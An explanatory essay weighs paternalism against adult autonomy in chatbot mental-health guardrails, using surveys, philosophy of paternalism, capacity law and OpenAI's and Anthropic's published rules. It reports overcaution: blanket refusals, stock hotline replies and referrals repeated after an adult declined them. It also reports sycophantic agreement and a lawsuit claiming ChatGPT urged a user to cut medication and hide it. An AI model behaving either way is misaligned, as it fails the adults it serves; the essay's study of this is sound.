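# Paternalism and adult autonomy in AI mental-health guardrails

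## What the dispute is about

A mental-health guardrail is any rule, training or filter that limits what a chatbot says or does to protect the user's mental health or life. Companies such as OpenAI build these limits into general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The limits apply to adults as well as teenagers, and some adults do not want them. The dispute is over whether a chatbot should keep a protection in place when an adult asks it to stop. Keeping it would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, or substituting one's own judgement for theirs, for their own good.

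### The forms a protection takes

Protections that reach adults come in six main forms.

- Refusing. The chatbot declines to engage with a request, either openly or by steering to another topic. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).
- Referring. The chatbot recommends a crisis line, a clinician, an emergency service or a trusted person. This is a crisis referral, and in ChatGPT it often takes the form of a local helpline number.
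- Redirecting. The chatbot keeps talking but moves away from what the person asked for, for instance by trying to calm the conversation or by suggesting a break after long use.
- Switching to another model. In late 2025 OpenAI said that it was routing sensitive chats to safer versions of its models, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The conversation goes on, but a different model writes the replies.
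- Ending the chat. The software closes the conversation, and the person has to start a new one or go elsewhere.
- Alerting someone. Since May 2026 an adult can name one other adult as a "Trusted Contact". If OpenAI's monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained staff then reads the case. If they agree that the danger looks serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

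A single reply can combine several guardrails. Someone who asks ChatGPT for self-harm instructions gets a refusal, a redirection towards something safer and a list of local crisis resources. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which some of the major chatbots readily answer ordinary questions about feeling less sad but respond to questions that signal danger with a blanket refusal or a standard hotline message. The paper attributes this pattern to developers' fear of liability.

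The most important question in the dispute is whether an adult can turn a protection off. A protection is fixed if the user cannot switch it off by asking, and a default if the user can change it. OpenAI's products contain both. Nobody receives an alert unless the adult has named a contact, and the adult can remove that contact in the settings at any time. The refusal to give self-harm instructions has no such setting, because OpenAI trained it into the model. Crisis referrals are harder to classify. OpenAI says that ChatGPT will continue to encourage people to contact hotlines or emergency services "when appropriate", and it announced no way for an adult to decline this in advance. If a user can sometimes talk the chatbot out of a referral and sometimes cannot, the referral is neither clearly fixed nor clearly a default, and the user cannot know beforehand whether asking will work.

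Few of the proposals for change would abolish fixed protections. Kaveladze and colleagues, who include Microsoft employees and staff of a company that sells suicide-prevention training, call the avoidant style of response unacceptable, but they would still have a chatbot recommend emergency care where the situation warrants it, "even when users push back". So the dispute is largely about which protections should be fixed, how early they should start, and what else the chatbot should do for the person.

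### How many adults seek support from chatbots

Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health depend heavily on how the question is worded. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used an AI tool in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those aged 50 and over. This measure is broad enough to include someone who once looked up the symptoms of an anxiety disorder. The same poll found that 9% of all adults had talked through personal mental-health concerns with an AI tool, as they might with a companion, which is closer to the conversations that guardrails interrupt.

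A second national survey, using a similar question, produced almost the same result. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five did (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

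Kaveladze and colleagues start from a lower figure, 13 to 17 million US adults, which comes from *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* by Stade, Tait and colleagues (2025). In that survey, 24% of participants used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, but the researchers scaled the result down because they judged that their sample contained too many early adopters of technology. Their estimate is 5 or 6% of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. Pew's one in ten would be about 26 million people, and KFF's 16% more than 40 million. The estimates differ partly because the questions were worded differently and partly because of the cautious adjustment. Growth probably accounts for some of the rest. RAND reported in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that use for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous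 or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in about a year among people aged 12 to 21, a group that only partly overlaps with adults. The 13 to 17 million is a reasonable conservative estimate for 2025 and probably too low for 2026.

*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found claims ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. Part of the spread comes from counting conversations instead of people. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, classed 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations as emotional in content. This can understate the share of people, since one person may have a hundred conversations about code and one about a divorce. Online polls err in the other direction. The five surveys that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while the fourteen that did not, or did not say, averaged 35.8%. The verified polls deserve more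 weight. Bodner and colleagues estimate the share at about 27% of AI users, but that figure is rough, partly because it averages different measures (KFF's 16%, which they included, is a share of all adults, not of AI users).

People in acute danger are a small fraction of users, but there are still many of them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites this alongside OpenAI's estimate of 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people a week worldwide. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) also gives a figure of more than a million. The count depends on OpenAI's own detection and includes only explicit signs.

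Some adults who turn to chatbots for mental-health help have few other options. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental-health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, and only 42% of those who had done so said they followed up with a mental-health professional. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental-health crisis, meaning a period of distress that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. Respondents commonly said they did so because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening other people. The researchers recruited them through a mental-health charity's website and newsletter, so the accounts help explain why people use chatbots in a crisis but can't be used to estimate how many do.

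### Why it sharpened in 2025 and 2026

Ethicists had been writing about therapy chatbots for years but had paid little attention to adults who object to the guardrails. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles published up to 2024. Of these, 52 discussed safety and harm, and 12 discussed autonomy.

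In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. The same month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises and described the company's work on safeguards. California lawmakers passed requirements for chatbots that interact with minors, but some of the cases involved adults. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) described Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 and confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend before she died. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to cut down her epilepsy medication and hide this from her doctors. Business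 Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* discussed that lawsuit alongside a 2026 study in *Science*, in which 11 AI models endorsed a user's position 49% more often than a human would. Such agreeableness is dangerous when a person is wrong about their own condition, though the study does not show that it caused any of these deaths. Meanwhile OpenAI was promising adults more freedom, and some adults were complaining that the new caution was condescending. Marketplace's *The promise and risks of AI for mental health support* (2026) noted that lawsuits and emotional use of chatbots were both growing. Each tightening of the rules therefore affected more people who had not asked for it.

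In June 2026, 36% of US adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for support with depression, 17% thought they do more to help, and 33% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but they too were more likely to say that chatbots hurt (41%) than help (23%).

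### Two cases

Two invented cases illustrate the disagreement. Both people are 34, so they are old enough to decide for themselves.

In Case A, a woman has had passive suicidal thoughts for years, meaning she sometimes wishes she were dead but does not intend to kill herself. She has a therapist and no suicide plan. At 2 a.m. she writes to a chatbot that the thoughts are back, and asks to talk without being given hotline numbers.

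Case B involves a man who has not slept for four days and believes the chatbot has revealed a mission to him. The chatbot has been urging him to rest, and he tells it to stop.

The two requests look alike, since in each an adult names a protection and asks the chatbot to leave it out. Most people will feel more inclined to grant hers than his, but the chatbot has only typed words to go on. It cannot check that the woman has a therapist or that "no plan" is true tonight, and it cannot see the man pacing his kitchen. A rule strict enough to block his request may also block hers, and if the chatbot took her at her word, it would have to do the same for him. The chatbot is also part of his trouble in a way it isn't part of hers, because he believes the mission came from it.

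### The questions at issue

The right outcome in either case depends on whether the person is competent to make the choice, whether the protection works, what the person loses by being protected, and whether consent makes a difference.

Competence here means decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A diagnosis does not remove it. The woman in case A appears to have it, as far as anyone can tell from text, because she knows what the hotline is and has decided she wants something else. The man in case B may not be able to weigh his decision. Days without sleep and a sudden sense of mission would lead a clinician to ask about mania or psychosis, either of which can distort his judgment of the advice to rest. Holding firm with him may be soft paternalism, which interferes only where a choice may not be informed, voluntary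 or competent. Holding firm with her would be hard paternalism if she is as she describes herself.

Even a justified interference has to achieve something. Ajmani and colleagues note from earlier research that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call them, but that few people call a number that appears without any connection to what they were saying. The woman in case A has probably seen the number many times. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. One adult may therefore get a referral she has declined while another who needed one gets none. In case B, a defender of the guardrail would need to show that another reminder to sleep makes the man more likely to sleep, or at least keeps the chatbot from reinforcing the belief.

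The harms are easy to overlook because the people affected close the window and say nothing. Kaveladze and colleagues argue, as a reason for redesign, that a stock referral can feel invalidating and discourage a person from seeking help again, but they did not measure this. The woman in case A might lose the only conversation available at that hour. The man in case B might leave for a chatbot that agrees with him. Giving way can also do harm, and in his case it could do much more harm than holding firm if the chatbot drops the subject of sleep and spends the night helping him plan the mission.

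Consent could change the answer in either direction. While calm, the woman in case A might tell the chatbot that she knows the hotline and doesn't want it brought up unless she mentions a plan. The man in case B, while well, might have asked the chatbot to keep urging rest even if he later objects angrily. Trusted Contact already lets an adult arrange one modest kind of help ahead of time. It does little for someone who waits until a crisis, because, as NPR pointed out, a person in crisis may struggle to set it up.

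## When overriding a competent adult can be justified

The philosophical debate about protecting adults from themselves predates chatbots and is mostly about the state. Its examples are laws on alcohol, drugs, seat belts and suicide. A chatbot company cannot fine or arrest anyone, so some of the debate's conclusions apply to guardrails much better than others.

### Mill and the unsafe bridge

Discussions usually start with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Philosophers call this the harm principle. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" (quoted in Coons and Weber's *Introduction* to a 2013 collection on paternalism). Mill still allows others to advise, instruct and persuade someone who is harming himself, and to keep away from him if they think they need to for their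 own sake.

Mill illustrated the limits of the rule with a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and then let him cross, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made an exception for children and for anyone "delirious, or in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents the full use of reason.

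The man in case B fits that exception closely if he is as ill as he sounds, but the woman in case A does not. She probably knows the danger better than the chatbot does, so on Mill's view the chatbot could mention the hotline but would have to leave the choice to her. However, the chatbot isn't forcing either of them to do anything. Urging someone to sleep and repeating a phone number are both persuasion, which Mill allowed even towards people in full possession of their faculties. The harm principle would apply much more directly to a law that forbade every chatbot to discuss suicide with adults.

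Mill's discussion of poison sales is closer to the case of guardrails, because poisons also had legitimate uses. He accepted warning labels because, he argued, no buyer could wish not to know that a product is poisonous. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for people with good reasons to want them. A blanket refusal to talk about suicide has the same defect, since it shuts out the bereaved parent and the woman in case A along with the person in danger.

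Mill was more willing to restrict sellers. Alcohol sellers profited when customers drank too much, and he thought this justified the state in demanding guarantees from them that would otherwise infringe liberty. A company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer is in a similar position. This matters most in case B, where the conversation may be helping to keep the man awake.

Critics have long doubted that Mill's own premises support such a strict rule. Dworkin argued in his 1972 essay *Paternalism* that a utilitarian argument, which rests on what produces the most good, can establish a presumption against interference but never an absolute ban. Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2012), arguing that people reason so badly that their choices often defeat their own goals, and that in many cases a government would serve those goals better by stopping them. Followers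 of Kant tend to take the opposite view, that denying an adult a decision, however foolish, uses her as a means to her own good.

Conly's argument is weaker in case A than it first appears. Conly starts from the goals a person already has, and the woman's goal is to get through the night. Forcing hotline numbers on her would serve that goal only if they helped her more than the conversation would. That is doubtful if, as Ajmani and colleagues noted, few people call numbers offered out of context.

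### Interfering in order to find out

Gerald Dworkin returned to the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, where he gives a three-part definition. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by omitting to do something, when

- the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
- the other person has not consented, and
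- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Each part is hard to apply in borderline cases. Dworkin describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty, since the pills are hers. The word "only" is also hard to satisfy, because people usually act for several reasons at once.

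The definition leaves open when paternalism is justified. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism. As Dworkin summarises it, others may step in when a person is not acting fully voluntarily, to give information or point out a flaw in the reasoning. If the person then makes a voluntary choice, they must respect it. In Dworkin's version of the bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear that he knew about the danger, but would have to let him go if he knew and meant to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him anyway.

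Soft paternalism therefore permits only temporary intervention, so that someone can find out the relevant facts. Dworkin sets out a similar argument for intervening against suicide. Because people know they are liable to depression, everyone thinking about it in advance would agree at least to short-term interventions to establish whether they were depressed and to try to treat it. This is a persuasive argument for interrupting someone, but it gives much less support to a restriction that involves no checking or continues after the checking is over.

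Dworkin also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. He suggests that we may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but perhaps not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. In case B, the man's belief that a chatbot has revealed a mission is a mistake about facts, although he would not agree. The woman in case A has made no such mistake. She disagrees with the guardrail's designers about what would help her tonight, and she has more experience of the matter than they do.

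### Nudges, defaults and fixed protections

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed helping people without overruling them, through what they call nudges. A nudge changes what people tend to do "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive", and people must be able to avoid it easily and cheaply. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein call their approach libertarian paternalism because the planner tries to benefit people while leaving every choice open.

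A suggestion to take a break is a nudge, and so is a helpline number at the end of a reply that otherwise engages with the person. Refusing a request is not a nudge, because it takes an option away. Thaler and Sunstein's distinction between nudging people and removing their options is close to the distinction between a default and a fixed protection. Their argument supports only the default, so defending a fixed protection requires another argument.

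Some critics object even to gentle influence because people often don't know about it. In the version of this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject the influence on learning of it and it would then stop working. By that test, moving a sensitive conversation to a different model without telling the user would limit the autonomy of anyone who would have objected. Secrecy may not be necessary. In a 2014 study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, Loewenstein and colleagues found that a default was no less effective when people knew that someone had chosen it because it usually works.

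Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, makes a different objection with two stories about a woman who works too much. In one, her husband reschedules her Friday meetings without asking, rents a sailboat and steers her out of the office over her meek protests. In the other, he always respects her decisions, but he gets their daughter to phone and say she misses her mother, hides his wife's BlackBerry and is slow to pass on messages from work. Cornell finds the husband's behavior in the second story more objectionable, though it involves less force and is easier to resist. Cornell grants that the marriage and its history affect how we judge both cases.

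This comparison is useful for designing referrals. A chatbot that openly refuses one request and then talks normally about everything else is a little like the husband with the sailboat, although a company doesn't have a marriage that might excuse the refusal. A chatbot that agrees to leave out the hotline and then includes it in every third reply is like the husband who hides the BlackBerry. The woman in case A could scroll past each hotline number in a second, but by the end of the evening she might have more reason to resent them than a single open refusal.

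### The objection that paternalism insults

Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism centres on disrespect. By her definition, which Cornell quotes, a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement or agency for another's, by act or omission, on matters that are properly the other's to control, because she regards her own as better or likely to be better. The behaviour need not aim at the other person's good. It also need not violate any separate right, since Shiffrin objects to the attitude behind it. Jonathan Quong, as Cholbi (2016) reports in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, refers instead to a negative judgement about the other person's abilities. Someone who locks away a friend's cigarettes may think the friend's willpower is poor without thinking that her own is any better.

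Cornell agrees that the wrong of paternalism is an insult, but he thinks the insult lies in what the action expresses, whatever the person intended. In one of his examples, a father buys his adult daughter a business suit because he sincerely believes she will like it, but she does not want to work in an office. The father can be paternalistic without meaning to be, just as people can be rude by accident.

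On any of these accounts, the objection still applies even if the guardrail is proven to work. If the woman in case A asks to talk without hotline numbers and receives one anyway, the reply implies that she can't judge what she needs, even if she calls the number and feels better.

Cholbi accepts that paternalism intrudes on a person's rational agency, and he thinks it remains a wrong even when there is evidence that the person is reasoning badly. But he treats this as a powerful objection that a large enough benefit can outweigh. The benefit must be weighed against the kind of intrusion. He thinks it is worse for a friend to disable the pop-up advertisements that feed your compulsive spending than to encourage thrift by asking for no birthday present. He also holds that an intrusion is not paternalistic if the person consents to it, and that rational persuasion is not paternalism.

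That last point changes the assessment of case B, because a chatbot that gives the man reasons to sleep is trying to persuade him, and on Cholbi's view persuasion does not bypass his judgement. The charge of paternalism is stronger if the chatbot pretends to drop the subject while steering him towards bed, or fakes a technical fault to end the conversation. Shiffrin could fairly reply that the topic was the man's to choose, but this is a small intrusion compared with four days without sleep.

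Another reply is that a general rule insults nobody. A company that applies one rule to hundreds of millions of people has formed no opinion of any of them, just as a railing on a bridge is no comment on a particular walker's balance. This argument works well for a published rule that the chatbot will never give instructions for suicide. It works less well when the chatbot gives a woman a referral moments after she explained why she did not want one, because the referral, unlike the railing, is a response to what she said.

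### What decision-making capacity requires

Soft paternalism depends on telling competent choices from incompetent ones, and medicine and law have developed tests for this. In 1988, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out four abilities that clinicians still assess. A patient should be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to their own situation, reason with it, and communicate a choice. A patient can understand the information without appreciating how it applies to him. For example, he may explain correctly what untreated diabetes does to people but remain convinced that it cannot happen to him.

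The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions made for adults in England and Wales who cannot make their own, has a similar list. A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision by any means. Failing one of these is enough, but the failure must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The Act does not list appreciation separately, so an assessor would usually have to consider it as part of using or weighing the information.

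The four abilities of Appelbaum and Grisso give different results in the two cases.

| Ability | Case A: declining hotline numbers | Case B: declining advice to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She knows what a hotline is and what it offers. | He can probably repeat that people need sleep. |
| Appreciation | She recognises the thoughts as a long-standing problem of her own. | He may believe that the mission exempts him from needing sleep. |
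| Reasoning | She can compare a call with the conversation she wants. | His reasoning may be orderly but start from the mission. |
| Communicating | Her request is clear. | His request is equally clear. |

The only row that a chatbot can read directly off the screen is the last one, where the two people do not differ.

Under the Act, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" and "at the material time", and the cause may be temporary. A man may be unable to weigh advice about sleep on Thursday night but able to do so on Sunday after ten hours in bed. Even on Thursday, he may be competent to choose his dinner. In case A, the relevant capacity is therefore her capacity to decide whether to see hotline numbers tonight. Whether she would be competent to decide to die is a separate question that she has not raised.

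Parliament requires people to assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity, and neither does a diagnosis that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. Anyone acting for a person who does lack capacity must consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose. They may restrain the person only to prevent harm, and only in proportion to its likelihood and seriousness.

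These rules were not written for chatbots, and they are hard to apply to a company. If OpenAI presumed capacity and could not rebut that presumption, it would have to do as the man in case B asked. A defender of the guardrail can reasonably say that Parliament made the presumption strong because a doctor or carer would be present to look into any doubts. A critic can reply that the lack of an assessment is a poor reason to treat every adult as if they had failed one. Both arguments have force, and together they favour protections that restrict people only slightly when nobody can assess their capacity.

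### Whether wanting to die is evidence of incapacity

Some people regard suicidal intent as a sign that a person cannot be deciding competently. The best argument for this is that depression can impair someone's ability to appreciate and weigh the relevant facts, even if she can recite them all. It can convince her that her family would be better off without her, or that nothing will ever improve. Another argument for intervening is that suicide ends every later choice. Mill would not enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all later freedom. He did not extend this reasoning to suicide when discussing the contract.

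The opposing argument is that inferring incapacity from a wish to die is circular. If wanting to die proves incapacity, no competent person can want to die, and there is nothing left to assess. The inference is also hard to reconcile with the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, under which neither an unwise decision nor a condition that invites unjustified assumptions is enough to establish incapacity. But the law does not rely on capacity alone. Civil commitment, which Dworkin lists among his examples of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows the authorities to detain people who are a danger to themselves.

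The more defensible position is that suicidal intent is a reason to assess capacity but does not settle whether the person has it. This justifies a delay for the assessment, especially if many suicidal crises pass, which is a question for clinical evidence. A chatbot can impose the delay but can't carry out the assessment. A refusal that soft paternalism would allow for an hour can therefore last indefinitely, and an indefinite refusal needs a hard paternalist or non-paternalist justification.

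Most of this dispute does not apply to the woman in case A, who has thoughts of death but no intent to act on them. If such thoughts alone made her incompetent, she would have been incompetent for years, including in every session with her therapist.

### Whether refusing to help is interference

A company accused of paternalism can deny that it has interfered with anyone. A chatbot that declines a request doesn't force or threaten the user, who remains free to look elsewhere. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves the money to another child, with instructions to use it for the first one's benefit. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty he has lost. An adult may likewise have no claim to a particular answer from ChatGPT.

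The company may also have its own reasons for refusing. In another of Cornell's examples, a host who serves no dessert is being paternalistic if he thinks his guests are getting fat, but not if he is saving money. A company might refuse because it fears a lawsuit, which is how Kaveladze and colleagues explain the blanket refusals. Or its staff might be unwilling to take part in a death. A person can decline to help with a suicide without judging whether the other person is competent, and this seems the strongest justification for a fixed refusal to give instructions.

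Against this, Cholbi argues that omissions can be paternalistic, because someone who withholds information for another person's benefit is still trying to control what she decides. Motive is also difficult to establish in a company, where lawyers, clinicians and engineers may all support one rule for different reasons. Grill (2018) makes this point about groups in general in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, and suggests that it gives us some reason not to call the action itself paternalistic. Cornell considers a helmet law that some legislators support for the riders' sake, some to cut health costs and some because helmet makers gave them money. He would instead judge the law by what it expresses.

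A company that justifies a refusal by self-interest can no longer defend it as care for the user, and it has to explain why she should bear the burden of its legal risk. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, raises the related worry that when software restricts people, it can be hard to tell whether the restriction serves their interests or the developer's, and there is no obvious person to ask.

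Market power also matters. Mill was content to leave sellers free because buyers were equally free to buy elsewhere. Chatbot users have less of that freedom if the main companies face similar lawsuits and adopt similar rules. Hofmann gives the example of a town where residents must accept the conditions of an automated scheduling system because it is the only way to obtain public benefits. Chatbot users, by contrast, can usually find another chatbot, but the alternatives may be poor at 2 a.m., especially for someone without health insurance. A lack of alternatives does not make a refusal coercive, but it makes the refusal harder on the person and gives the company a stronger reason to offer something in its place.

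The defence therefore works better for some protections than for others. It is strong when the chatbot refuses to supply suicide instructions or to help the man in case B plan his mission. It is weak for adding a hotline number against the woman's wishes, because adding something is not declining to take part. It is weakest for alerting a third party without the adult's consent, although Trusted Contact avoids that problem by requiring the adult to name the contact.

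### Whether software can judge voluntariness

Only someone who can tell whether a choice is voluntary can practice soft paternalism. The philosopher Michael Kühler, writing about health apps, found it "hard to imagine" how an app could check this. Hofmann disagrees, arguing that an AI system can adapt information to the person, check whether she has understood the key points, and let the result determine what happens next.

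Hofmann's reply succeeds for understanding, the easiest part of autonomy to assess. But he says autonomy also requires decision-making competence and voluntariness, and a comprehension check reveals little about either. The man in case B could correctly answer every question about the effects of sleep loss and still think himself exempt. Hofmann's article is conceptual, so it doesn't test whether a system can make such assessments reliably with distressed people. Kühler's doubt does leave out some evidence available to software, such as messages sent at all hours for four days, though this doesn't show how often software misreads such signs. The chatbot in case B would also have conflicting roles, because it would be assessing a belief it may have helped create.

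A modest version is still possible. In case A the chatbot could ask whether tonight is different from other nights and whether she has a plan, tell her once that the hotline is available, and then do as she asks unless her answers change. This is close to what Feinberg's view requires, and if the chatbot has misjudged her competence, she still has the number. The same few questions would be a poor basis for doing as the man asks. But he loses little if he turns out to be well and the chatbot has kept advising rest and declined to help with the mission, so it can do both without first establishing that he lacks capacity.

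## How fixed protections are written, triggered and applied

Decisions a company made before the conversation began mostly determine whether a chatbot would ask the woman in case A if she has a plan, and then respect her wish to see no hotline numbers. The company wrote rules, trained a model to follow them, and may have added separate software to detect signs of danger. Protections may come from any of these, but only some of them change in response to her requests.

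### From a message to a reply

When someone mentions suicide to ChatGPT, the model receives the message along with the earlier conversation, anything the product has stored about that person, and sometimes hidden instructions from OpenAI. It then writes a reply. OpenAI has trained the model to follow a public rulebook, the Model Spec, so the reply tends to reflect the company's view of how to answer such a message.

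Other software can act on the same conversation, such as a classifier, which sorts text into categories like "possible suicidal intent" and "no sign of danger". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts of the product outside the model. When a classifier flags a message, a company can block the reply, insert a standard crisis message, pass the conversation to a different model (as OpenAI has done with some sensitive chats since September 2025) or send it to a human reviewer.

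A user's request may change how the model responds, but it usually has no effect on a classifier, which scans for signs of danger and doesn't follow her instructions. If a hotline number appears after she has declined it, she can't tell whether the model misjudged her, followed a rule or was overridden by other software.

The written rules are also an imperfect guide to what the model will do. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training may have learned them for the wrong reasons and go wrong elsewhere. The model may therefore break a rule that no user can override in some conversations, or keep applying a default after a user has asked for a permitted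 change.

### What adults can change in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. Nobody can override a Root rule in a conversation. Only OpenAI can set or change System rules, which it may vary with a user's characteristics, including age. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models control the Developer level. Users can change User-level rules by asking explicitly, unless the developer has said otherwise. Even implicit cues in the context can override Guidelines.

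The rules that matter most for mental health are spread across three of these levels.

| Rule | Level | Can an adult using ChatGPT change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | No |
| Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Root | No |
| Respect real-world ties (do not draw the user away from other people) | Root | No |
| Give information without the definitive advice a licensed professional should give | Developer | No, but an app's developer can |
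| Support users in mental-health discussions | User | Yes, by asking explicitly |

These levels come from the October 2025 text, in which OpenAI extended the self-harm rule to delusions and mania and added the rule on real-world ties. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe both revisions as largely about teenagers and list no change to the adult rules on self-harm.

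The woman in case A can get part of what she wants under these rules. The instruction to offer crisis resources "when appropriate" is at the User level, so her explicit request should count. The Root rule still requires the model to convey that she is not alone and that people and resources can help, and to advise immediate help if she is in imminent danger. It also covers indirect signs, such as remarks about everyone being better off without her, when the context strongly suggests a credible risk. Together, the rules most naturally mean that the model may leave out the crisis line number tonight, but must still be willing to discuss help and must raise it again if she mentions a plan.

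A model might not learn that reading. OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample conversations, and its approved replies to people who mention killing themselves include a helpline. None of the samples in these sections shows a user who has already declined one. Training on such examples could easily teach a model to give the number even after a user has declined it, which would help explain why users can't know beforehand whether asking the model to leave it out will work.

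The rules are stricter for the man in case B. In one sample exchange, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep, believes he is approaching universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply acknowledges his energy, suggests rest, encourages him to talk to a professional or someone he trusts, and does not search for flights. A reply that celebrates his energy and lists flights breaks the rule. Because this is a Root rule, the man in case B cannot make the chatbot help with his mission by telling it to stop worrying. The sample covers only one exchange, so it does not settle whether the chatbot should keep urging him to sleep after he has repeatedly objected.

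OpenAI expects the response to vary with the signs of distress. In one example, a user says that newscasters can read his thoughts but shows no distress. The approved reply does not agree with the belief and gently asks whether the broadcast ever differed from what he was thinking. When he adds that this is starting to stress him and asks why they are targeting him, the approved reply still does not agree, but it also suggests a clinician or trusted person and gives a crisis line in case he feels unsafe.

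OpenAI's published rules also prohibit some of the replies that users complain about most. If someone has suicidal thoughts, the model violates the rules by saying only that it is not a therapist and giving a hotline number, or by professing discomfort and changing the subject. OpenAI says that the model "should never change or quit the conversation". The blanket responses that Kaveladze and colleagues described would therefore break these rules if ChatGPT gave them. This is a good reason to separate complaints about a company's rules from complaints about software that breaks them.

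OpenAI says it prefers to place as many instructions as possible at the Guideline level, "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". It reserves Root rules for limits it considers necessary for the full range of people and businesses using its models. Even under the rule on imminent harm, the model should avoid "overstepping or being judgmental". But OpenAI's stated goals also include protecting itself from legal and reputational harm, so its fixed rules may not all exist only for the user's sake.

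The same levels work differently in an app that another company builds on the model. A developer could tell the model to leave out hotline suggestions or to include them in every conversation about mood, and that instruction would outrank the user's. No developer could authorise the model to encourage self-harm. An adult who leaves ChatGPT for a specialised journalling app may therefore find the defaults looser or tighter and have less power to change them.

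### How Anthropic's constitution differs

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude explains the company's reasons at length and relies more on the model's judgement than on ranked rules. It includes a short list of hard constraints that nobody can unlock. The list covers catastrophic or extreme harms, such as child sexual abuse material and weapons capable of mass casualties, but not self-harm.

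Other protections depend on who wants to change them. An operator, Anthropic's term for a business that builds a product on Claude, can restrict what Claude discusses but cannot stop it from pointing a user to emergency services or giving basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users can change some defaults. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user who wants to talk about personal struggles asks Claude not to suggest professional help, and Claude may agree if there are no signs of risk.

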